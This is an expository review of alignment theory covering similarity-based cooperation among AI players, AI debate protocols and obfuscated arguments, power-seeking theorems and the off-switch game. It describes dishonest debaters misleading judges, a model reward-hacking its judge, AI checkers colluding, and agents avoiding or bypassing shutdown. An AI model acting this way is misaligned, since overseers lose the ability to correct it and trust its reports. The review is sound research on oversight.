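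In their simplest example, a policy is a threshold. Each policy receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each policy, uniformly between 0 and 1. The policy cooperates if its number is at or below its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate, and with G = 3 each player gets 3. Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9. Her policy now cooperates 80 percent of the time, and her opponent's cooperates 90 percent of the time. She gains 0.2 from defecting more and loses 0.3 from her opponent's defections, for a total of 2.9. No other change to her threshold helps either, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. It remains one as long as G is at least 2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in the ordinary game.

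The shape of the noise matters here but its size does not, because players facing noise ten times larger can use thresholds ten times higher. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so only a policy that cooperates unconditionally would always cooperate. An opponent could exploit such a policy, which makes full cooperation impossible. When G is 2, the highest equilibrium threshold is at the peak of the noise distribution, so each policy cooperates at most half the time. Cooperation also becomes harder if players can sometimes fake a reading of zero.

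Oesterheld and colleagues' first general theorem is permissive. For any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. This includes lopsided outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other does so two-thirds of the time. Their second theorem rules these out as the best equilibrium, under conditions on both the game and the measure:

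- The game is the same for both players, and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does.
- The measure treats the players alike.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.
- A player can look as different as possible from the opponent and still play almost any strategy she likes, so a high reading reveals nothing about her.

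Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both then cooperate with the same probability. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this probability is high, or that the players will find the equilibrium.

Experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that cooperation is difficult to learn. They trained neural networks on a harder Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network has to learn. Full cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −5. When two networks took turns learning to respond to each other, all 26 runs moved broadly toward mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this preliminary training, then partly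 unlearned this cooperation as they learned to respond to each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. So cooperation can persist between imperfect copies, but here it depended on the preliminary training.

Later work tests language models that no one trained for such games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. With no mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of its answers, but went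 back to defecting at higher similarity. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. These results are based on ten answers per setting, and newer models may behave differently.

Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turned this into an equilibrium concept, in which an agent considering a switch in strategy assumes the other will make the same switch with probability b. With G = 2, an agent that switches from cooperation to defection always gains 1, and also loses 2 if the other agent switches too. Cooperation is therefore stable when b is greater than 1/2, much like one-boxing with a fallible predictor. A causal reasoner who sees the similarity as mere correlation would reject this calculation.

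The calculation can only be as reliable as the score. When Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Real measurements also gave conflicting scores. On a difficult academic exam, the models' answers differed so much that scores based on them led to almost constant defection. Yet when the models read one another's answers and reasoning on the same exam, they judged themselves to be very similar and cooperated much more. Scores based on agreement in moral dilemmas or personality tests recovered about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. An agent that cooperates because of such a score may have no real evidence about what the other will do, and Kundu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate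 it with fabricated scores.

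## Unlimited computing power in AI debate

Duclaux and colleagues worried that AI systems meant to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on the checks. AI debate is meant to prevent this by making the systems opponents. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge about a question too hard for the judge to answer alone. Each system states an answer, then the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one system can win only if the other loses, neither gains by helping the other mislead the judge.

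"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate over where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, rather than compare everything about the two places. A complete answer would be a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, but a debate follows a single path through it.

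### Counting primes with a perfect opponent

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are up to 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice says 169. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 73, so he points to that half. Alice must then split it the same way, and after about ten rounds she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add and test whether one number is prime. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the range contains about 10^301 numbers, but the debate takes only about 1,000 rounds.

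Irving and colleagues prove a general version for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both AIs play perfectly in a debate of polynomial length. A polynomial-time judge can settle only the problems in P when working alone, and those in NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof, when checking the answer of a single AI. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than either class.

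The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the true number of primes in every range Alice names. For numbers of 1,000 binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^500 steps. They called the theorem an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They based the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting.

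Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that when debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge can settle any problem that debate can settle by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. After the ordinary debate, one debater writes out the calculation that the judge would have done to reach a verdict. The other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. They estimate that the judge would read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, or closer to 60 if the judge's original calculation takes a number of steps equal to the cube of the input's length. They list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

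### A flaw that neither debater can find

The trouble with bounded debaters became clear when people tried the method. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before judges who reasoned well but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters at first relied on evasion and ambiguity, which new rules dealt with, but no rule dealt with what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was flawed, although neither could find the flaw. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

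RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, illustrates the problem. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor such numbers. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and splits this into two subclaims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but if he could reliably identify a false one at every split, he could factor the number.

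A dishonest debater can also defend any false claim F by picking a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, then asserting both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, the second statement is false if A is true and true if A is false, so exactly one of the two statements is false. Someone who is unsure about A can't tell which one to attack. A similar trick splits each of the two again, and after ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 subclaims, exactly one of which is false. An honest debater who picks one at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

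The judge can't simply side with whoever says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say that about a long, correct argument. A judge who checks individual steps will find that all of them are right in a correct argument and almost all of them are right in an obfuscated one. The RSA argument looks suspicious, and Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater might be able to explain why, but they saw no similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

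They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out, which a judge may use random choices to check. Many theorists suspect that MA is no larger than NP. If they are right, debate would add almost nothing to a single AI's answer. Barnes and Christiano never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they hoped that an AI's own concepts would let it navigate arguments too long for people to read. In Musgrave's terms, they treated the limits on computing power as negligible, and the experiments suggested otherwise.

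### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version of debate that works for debaters with limited computing power. In its simplest form, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, including the steps that call for human judgment. The other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, little more than the calculation itself takes. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the calculation is.

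Obfuscation fails here because Alice can't leave a subclaim unsupported. If she claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, she has to write out an argument in steps small enough for Bob to check each one.

The drawback is that somebody must write out the full argument in a form people could check. An AI that proposes a change to a large program would have to document how every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. *Debate update* had already mentioned this option and its limit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the limit matters because an argument may be short in a form only an AI can judge, but far too long for the AI to produce once it is expanded into steps for people.

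The 2023 paper also relaxes the assumption that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and must decide whether one has a serious flaw. She states the probability that a person would say it does, perhaps 75 percent. If Bob objects, a number of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent. This works only if small changes in such probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. If changing every probability by at most one percentage point can change the chance of the final answer by at most K points, the number of judgments grows with K². Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this number constant when K is constant, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol as printed requires about 20 million judgments of the one disputed step. Constants in such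 proofs are usually larger than necessary, so a careful design would probably need far fewer judgments.

### Probabilities in place of accusations

In 2025 some of the same researchers returned to splitting claims into subclaims. The current version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. Alice then picks a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong he was and on whether she got the direction right.

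Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, for which his estimate is only 10 points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will be off by at most about 1 point. Bob therefore loses very little without ever finding the flaw. He only has to give probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth.

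Under the theorem, for any Alice there is a Bob who can do this without much more computing power than she has. However, the bound on Bob's work rises about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The proof also constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential time to obtain. It therefore shows that a small enough Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him.

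A drawback of this protocol is that Alice's argument has to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, and the errors can be correlated in any way. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for every ε. A chain of ten steps that all have to be true is only 10-stable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, then each step is wrong with a probability of only 10 percent, but the conclusion is always wrong. Bob can therefore defeat a correct but unstable argument by casting slight doubt on every step.

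The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. An honest Bob can still win on average when Alice's argument is unstable, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example of what the protocol rejects, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit those in Lean and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

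The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are coauthors on the corrected version of July 2026. The old definition limited changes in the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others, while the new one limits changes in each subclaim's probability on its own. These probabilities can differ greatly. If exactly one of ten steps is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, each has a 10 percent chance of being false, but once the other nine turn out to be true, the last is certain to be false.

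Even the corrected theorem guarantees less than doubly-efficient debate does. It holds on average over some distribution of questions, so the debaters may still get a few wrong. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds a good reply. Bob's reply can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, so he may have to learn a new reply whenever she changes her strategy.

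### Ninety-nine papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, and now also says which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random to examine further. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

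In the main example, an AI has written a research paper and needs to defend one of the paper's modeling assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 published papers on it and Alice says that 66 of them support it. If the assumption in fact lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random catches her with probability at least 1/4, and ten independent checks catch her about 94 percent of the time.

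If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim can overturn the majority, so Bob must check all 50.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the study of how many queries an algorithm must make. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. When Alice claims 66 papers, any 17 errors among them overturn the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to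 its weight, so if Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/ρ. This is the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability.

If the argument has d levels, the chance that a debate follows the lie to the bottom level is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, so running about 3,000 debates would catch a lie 95 percent of the time. By comparison, a five-level argument that splits every claim into 99 has about 9.5 billion questions at the bottom.

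Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a worst-case guarantee. If Alice's answer to a particular question is wrong, Bob will catch her with at least the stated probability, whatever she does. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, without adapting to Alice or knowing which subclaims are false. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. An honest Alice still has to find a decomposition with low sensitivity and be able to answer every subclaim in it, so the protocol doesn't help with correct arguments whose sensitivity is inherently high.

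### Human judgment as a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the questions at the bottom are all different, and the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask. Then even a checker who sees the whole tree of subclaims and has an honest Bob's help needs on the order of ρ^d judgments for a tree with d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, being right 90 percent of the time takes at least 820 judgments, including those Bob predicts himself. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one answer from an actual person here, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion questions.

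Getting past this limit on arguments of this kind therefore requires dropping one of its assumptions. The natural one to drop is that human judgment is a black box, which people and programs can question but not look inside. All earlier theory of debate also makes this assumption. Classical results on interactive proofs show how much there is to gain, since a single untrusted prover can prove the answer to any problem in PSPACE to a polynomial-time checker that can read the computation's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment, but weaker access might help.

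In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful, and they use a single AI instead. Their result shows how additional structure can help. If the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose values are tightly linked to one another, the checker has to consult it only once, however complicated the computation. Any database can be converted into such a formula, but there is no reason to think human judgment can.

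Chen and colleagues also have a result that keeps the black box. If a conclusion stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the checker needs only about 1/ε spot checks. Li and colleagues point out that this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, so the single-AI approach faces much the same restriction on arguments as debate. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocols are secure only if the cheating AI is limited to polynomial time. These protocols therefore benefit from the kind of limit on computing power that undermined the original form of debate.

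Most of this work also assumes that the judge answers consistently and is right by definition. The protocol of Li and colleagues treats human judgment as a fixed function, so if people are reliably wrong about some kind of question, honest debaters will defend the wrong answer. Random mistakes also matter, because the protocol depends on detecting rare events. If the judge makes a mistake in 1 percent of cases, then in 3,000 debates with ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice would lose about 30 through the judge's mistakes alone, and a dishonest Alice might lose only about 3 more. Asking several people and taking the majority answer, as Chen and colleagues suggest, would reduce random mistakes but not the errors that people share.

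The 2023 paper allows for judges whose answers vary at random but leaves open what happens when judges give wrong answers on some subset of questions. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and raises the question of whether approximate predictions would be enough.

### What experiments can test

Irving and colleagues thought that above some threshold of judging ability, only the AI systems' own abilities would limit debate, but they didn't know whether people were above it. In one of their experiments, the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it classified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. Both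 players searched for good moves with full access to the judge, so they played almost as perfectly as the theorem assumes.

Language models give a more realistic test. Early attempts to train them as debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that its training did. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with one-sided advice from a single model on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped more, but only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of ability. This fits the idea of a threshold, but it doesn't show whether human judges are above it, especially on much harder questions.

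*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides evidence about judges with systematic errors. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. When they trained a single model to maximize the judge's scores, the scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training with debate reduced this problem, which is encouraging because no theorem about debate covers a judge with exploitable systematic errors.

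Results for prover-estimator debate are less encouraging. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory and still reported misaligned incentives. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one.

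## Perfect optimization by machines and perfect judgment by humans

Most theorems about debate treat the judge's answers as right by definition. Two other well-known results in alignment theory also depend on a decision-maker that never makes mistakes. One is that most machines that always find the best policy for their goals would avoid shutdown. The other is that a machine would accept shutdown if it worked under a perfectly rational person.

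### Counting reward functions

Researchers such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that intelligent agents would tend to gain power and keep themselves running, because both are useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into theorems.

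Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with fixed rules for how each action leads from one state to the next. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a reward that comes t steps later counts γᵗ as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

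where V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onward, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

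The main theorem counts the permutations of a reward function, which are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. It applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Let D and D′ be two sets of the agent's long-run options, such as states where it could stay forever. Suppose that relabeling the states turns D′ into part of D, and that neither set shares states with the agent's other long-run options. Then at least as many permutations favor ending up in D as favor D′. Shutdown offers only one long-run option, so optimal agents tend to avoid it when they have several others.

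In a small example, an agent can go left, which leads to shutdown, S, or go right and choose among three other end states, A, B and C. If the four rewards are all different, they can be ranked in 24 ways. S comes first in 6 of these, and A, B or C comes first in the other 18. An optimal agent goes right in those 18, so if all the rankings are equally likely, it avoids shutdown with a probability of 75 percent.

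The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. An optimal robot may pass through the center of a room even if it would rarely stay there forever, but it can't pass through shutdown. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They grant that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalize.

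*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more recent no-go theorem that allows for partial observation. It concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, in agents that only maximize expected reward. But the theorem assumes that shutdown yields 0 reward forever, while tampering with the reward yields more than twice the largest ordinary reward at every later step. It therefore assumes the incentive to misbehave, whereas Turner and colleagues derive theirs by counting.

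### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that the counting argument doesn't need optimal agents. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter θ, such as a reward function, and write p(X | θ) for the probability that the agent's outcome is in the set X. The parameter favors Y over X if p(Y | θ) is greater than p(X | θ).

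A procedure is retargetable if rearranging its parameter redirects its behavior. It is n-retargetable from X to Y if each parameter setting that favors X has n rearrangements that favor Y, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for any parameter setting of an n-retargetable procedure, at least n times as many rearrangements favor Y as favor X.

In the small example, swapping S with A, B or C turns each of the 6 rankings with S on top into one that favors going right. These swaps produce 18 different rankings, so the procedure is 3-retargetable. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many rankings favor right as left, while this one gives the ratio of 3 to 1.

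An agent can be careless and still meet the condition. Suppose it picks its favorite end state half the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. If S is its favorite, it ends up in S 62.5 percent of the time. If A is its favorite, it goes right 87.5 percent of the time. So the agent is still more likely to go right under three quarters of the rankings. The same is true of an agent that always picks the end state it likes least.

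A machine that goes left regardless of its reward function is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An incompetent machine may not be retargetable either. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning program DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so the rewards that Turner and Tadepalli consider can't redirect it to another room. Go-Explore, a later program that explores much better, probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning methods generally become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks.

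The result also depends on what the parameter rearranges. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and will die unless it chooses "down". If rewards attach directly to the actions, at least four times as many settings lead the player to choose one of the other four actions, so it dies under most settings. If rewards attach to the outcomes the player reaches, most settings lead it to choose "down", because more outcomes are available if it survives. The theorem therefore predicts self-preservation only for agents whose training directs them toward outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli call other agents less concerning but also less useful in practice.

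### How evenly training picks goals

Both theorems count parameter settings, but predicting a real machine's behavior requires knowing how likely each setting is. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If training ranked S highest 95 percent of the time in the small example, the machine would avoid shutdown only 5 percent of the time, which is consistent with both theorems.

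The prediction can hold even if some rankings are more likely than others. If no ranking is more than k times as likely as any other, the machine goes right with a probability of at least 3/(3 + k), which is more than half as long as k is below 3. With a million end states on the right, k could be almost a million, so a large set of options makes the argument much more robust. But the theorems don't limit k, and the purpose of training is to make some goals far more likely than others. Without perfect optimization, the argument depends instead on the assumption that training picks goals evenly enough.

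Turner became more cautious about the argument in his writing. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Another piece he wrote that year, cited in a footnote to the retargetability paper, argues that capable learning algorithms do not necessarily produce agents that try to maximize their reward. Reward changes the network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. If so, counting reward functions is different from counting the goals that trained agents will have.

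Turner and Tadepalli reply to this worry with what they label speculation. Changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities, and training an agent on different rewards would probably give it different internal goals. This is plausible, and it would make trained agents retargetable in a loose sense. But the theorem applies only if rearranging the rewards redirects behavior in the particular pattern that the proof counts, and the prediction then still requires an even enough spread of goals.

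### More power and less certainty

Philosophers have also challenged the theorems. According to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Thorstad thinks they fail to show what they are supposed to, and Gallow doubts that power is useful for most goals in the required sense. Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea. He drops the assumption that agents maximize a sum of rewards over time and allows any utility function over final outcomes. He still assumes perfect optimization, since his agents always maximize expected utility.

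His "random agent" has a utility function that could be almost anything. Exchanging the utilities of two outcomes makes a utility function neither more nor less likely, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about. He proves four positive results for an agent choosing between two positions:

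| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries and some more | It is more likely to choose this position |
| A set of lotteries that extends beyond the other set in every direction | It chooses this position with probability 1 |
| All the other position's lotteries and some more, after relabeling outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose this position |
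| A set that extends beyond the other in every direction, after relabeling outcomes | It is more likely to choose this position |

The results in the first two rows don't depend on an even spread of goals, because adding lotteries to a set can't make the best lottery in it worse. In the small example, if a machine that goes right could also switch itself off later and end up in exactly state S, no reward function would make going left the better choice. Tarsney makes a similar argument about survival, on the idealized assumption that a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing.

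He admits that real choices rarely have this form, since most actions involve giving something up. For example, people who press an off switch usually want the machine off now, so shutting down later is a different outcome.

His negative result is that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will prefer. A case with four outcomes illustrates the problem:

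- In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the other three with a probability of 1/3.
- In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gets each of the others with a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position more agents prefer depends on how common each type is, and the assumptions about random agents don't specify this.

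The incompleteness matters less if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal makes such power attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or seeking it has serious drawbacks. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict rather little in a world of many competing powers. He also offers no argument that real AI systems will have random goals, which the counting theorems need to assume.

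### A machine that wants to be corrected

The second result began as an attempt to design a machine with a reason to accept shutdown. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyzed, a robot wants to maximize a person's utility but isn't sure what she wants. It is considering an action with an unknown value U to her, and it has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass her, which is worth E[U], the average value of U given the robot's beliefs.
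- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer to her, and she either lets it act or switches it off.

A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is worth at least as much as either other choice. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is worth strictly more, so the robot prefers it.

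Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it is bad. The robot gains from deferring because her choice carries information about the action's value. If lightning triggered the off switch with a fixed probability instead, waiting would never be worth more than the better of acting at once and switching off.

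### When the person makes mistakes

Now let the person choose wrongly with probability e, whatever the value of the action. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. A person who is wrong half the time would leave the robot with an expected value of 1, so it would do better to bypass her.

More generally, if the action is worth +10 with probability p and otherwise −10, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least 1/2, the robot gains by deferring only if the person's error rate e is below 1 − p, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own best guess.

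| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time | Robot defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 | Never |

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 never defers to a fallible person, because her mistakes can only lower its payoff. If she never made mistakes, the robot would be indifferent between deferring and acting.

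This relaxation had a different effect from Turner and Tadepalli's. Their conclusion about power kept its form without perfect optimization but came to depend on how training distributes goals. Without perfect human judgment, the conclusion about the off switch changes from "the robot always defers" to "the robot defers if the person's judgment is good enough compared with its own". This new condition is clear and could in principle be checked. But as a robot learns more about what people want, it tolerates fewer mistakes from them, so a very confident machine has the weakest incentive to defer.

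Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also studied a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

Here β measures how unreliable the person is. With β = 10, she chooses wrongly about 27 percent of the time when 10 units are at stake, but only about 5 percent of the time when 30 are. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's best other choice is

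σ² × (the average slope of π) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how strongly her choice responds to the action's value. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is less certain and her choices track U closely, and less reason when it expects a large gain or loss.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot very unsure of everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it defer more readily but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also noted that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it had another source, a robot might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

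### Learning what the person wants

Later work examined whether the result depends on the simplicity of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) let chance decide whether the robot is uncertain and whether the human is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that an irrational human in that version unrealistically always picks the worse option, and that the robot never learns what the human wants. In their version, the human first sends the robot a list of preferences, such as between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to replace her usual recipe with a new one, leave it unchanged or defer to her.

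"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human. If the human sometimes errs, deferring is never optimal for a robot with no uncertainty, and for an uncertain robot the best choice depends on the numbers, as in the table above. Uncertainty is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for deferring to a fallible human to be optimal.

The result also assumes that asking the human does not lower the payoff. If each message does lower it, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

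Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's utility function from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of that function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to the human. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, each by one of three methods, sometimes deferred and made broadly similar decisions. So the benefit of uncertainty doesn't seem to require perfect Bayesian reasoning by the robot. The simulations do assume that the human and robot start from the same prior, which Benavoli and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

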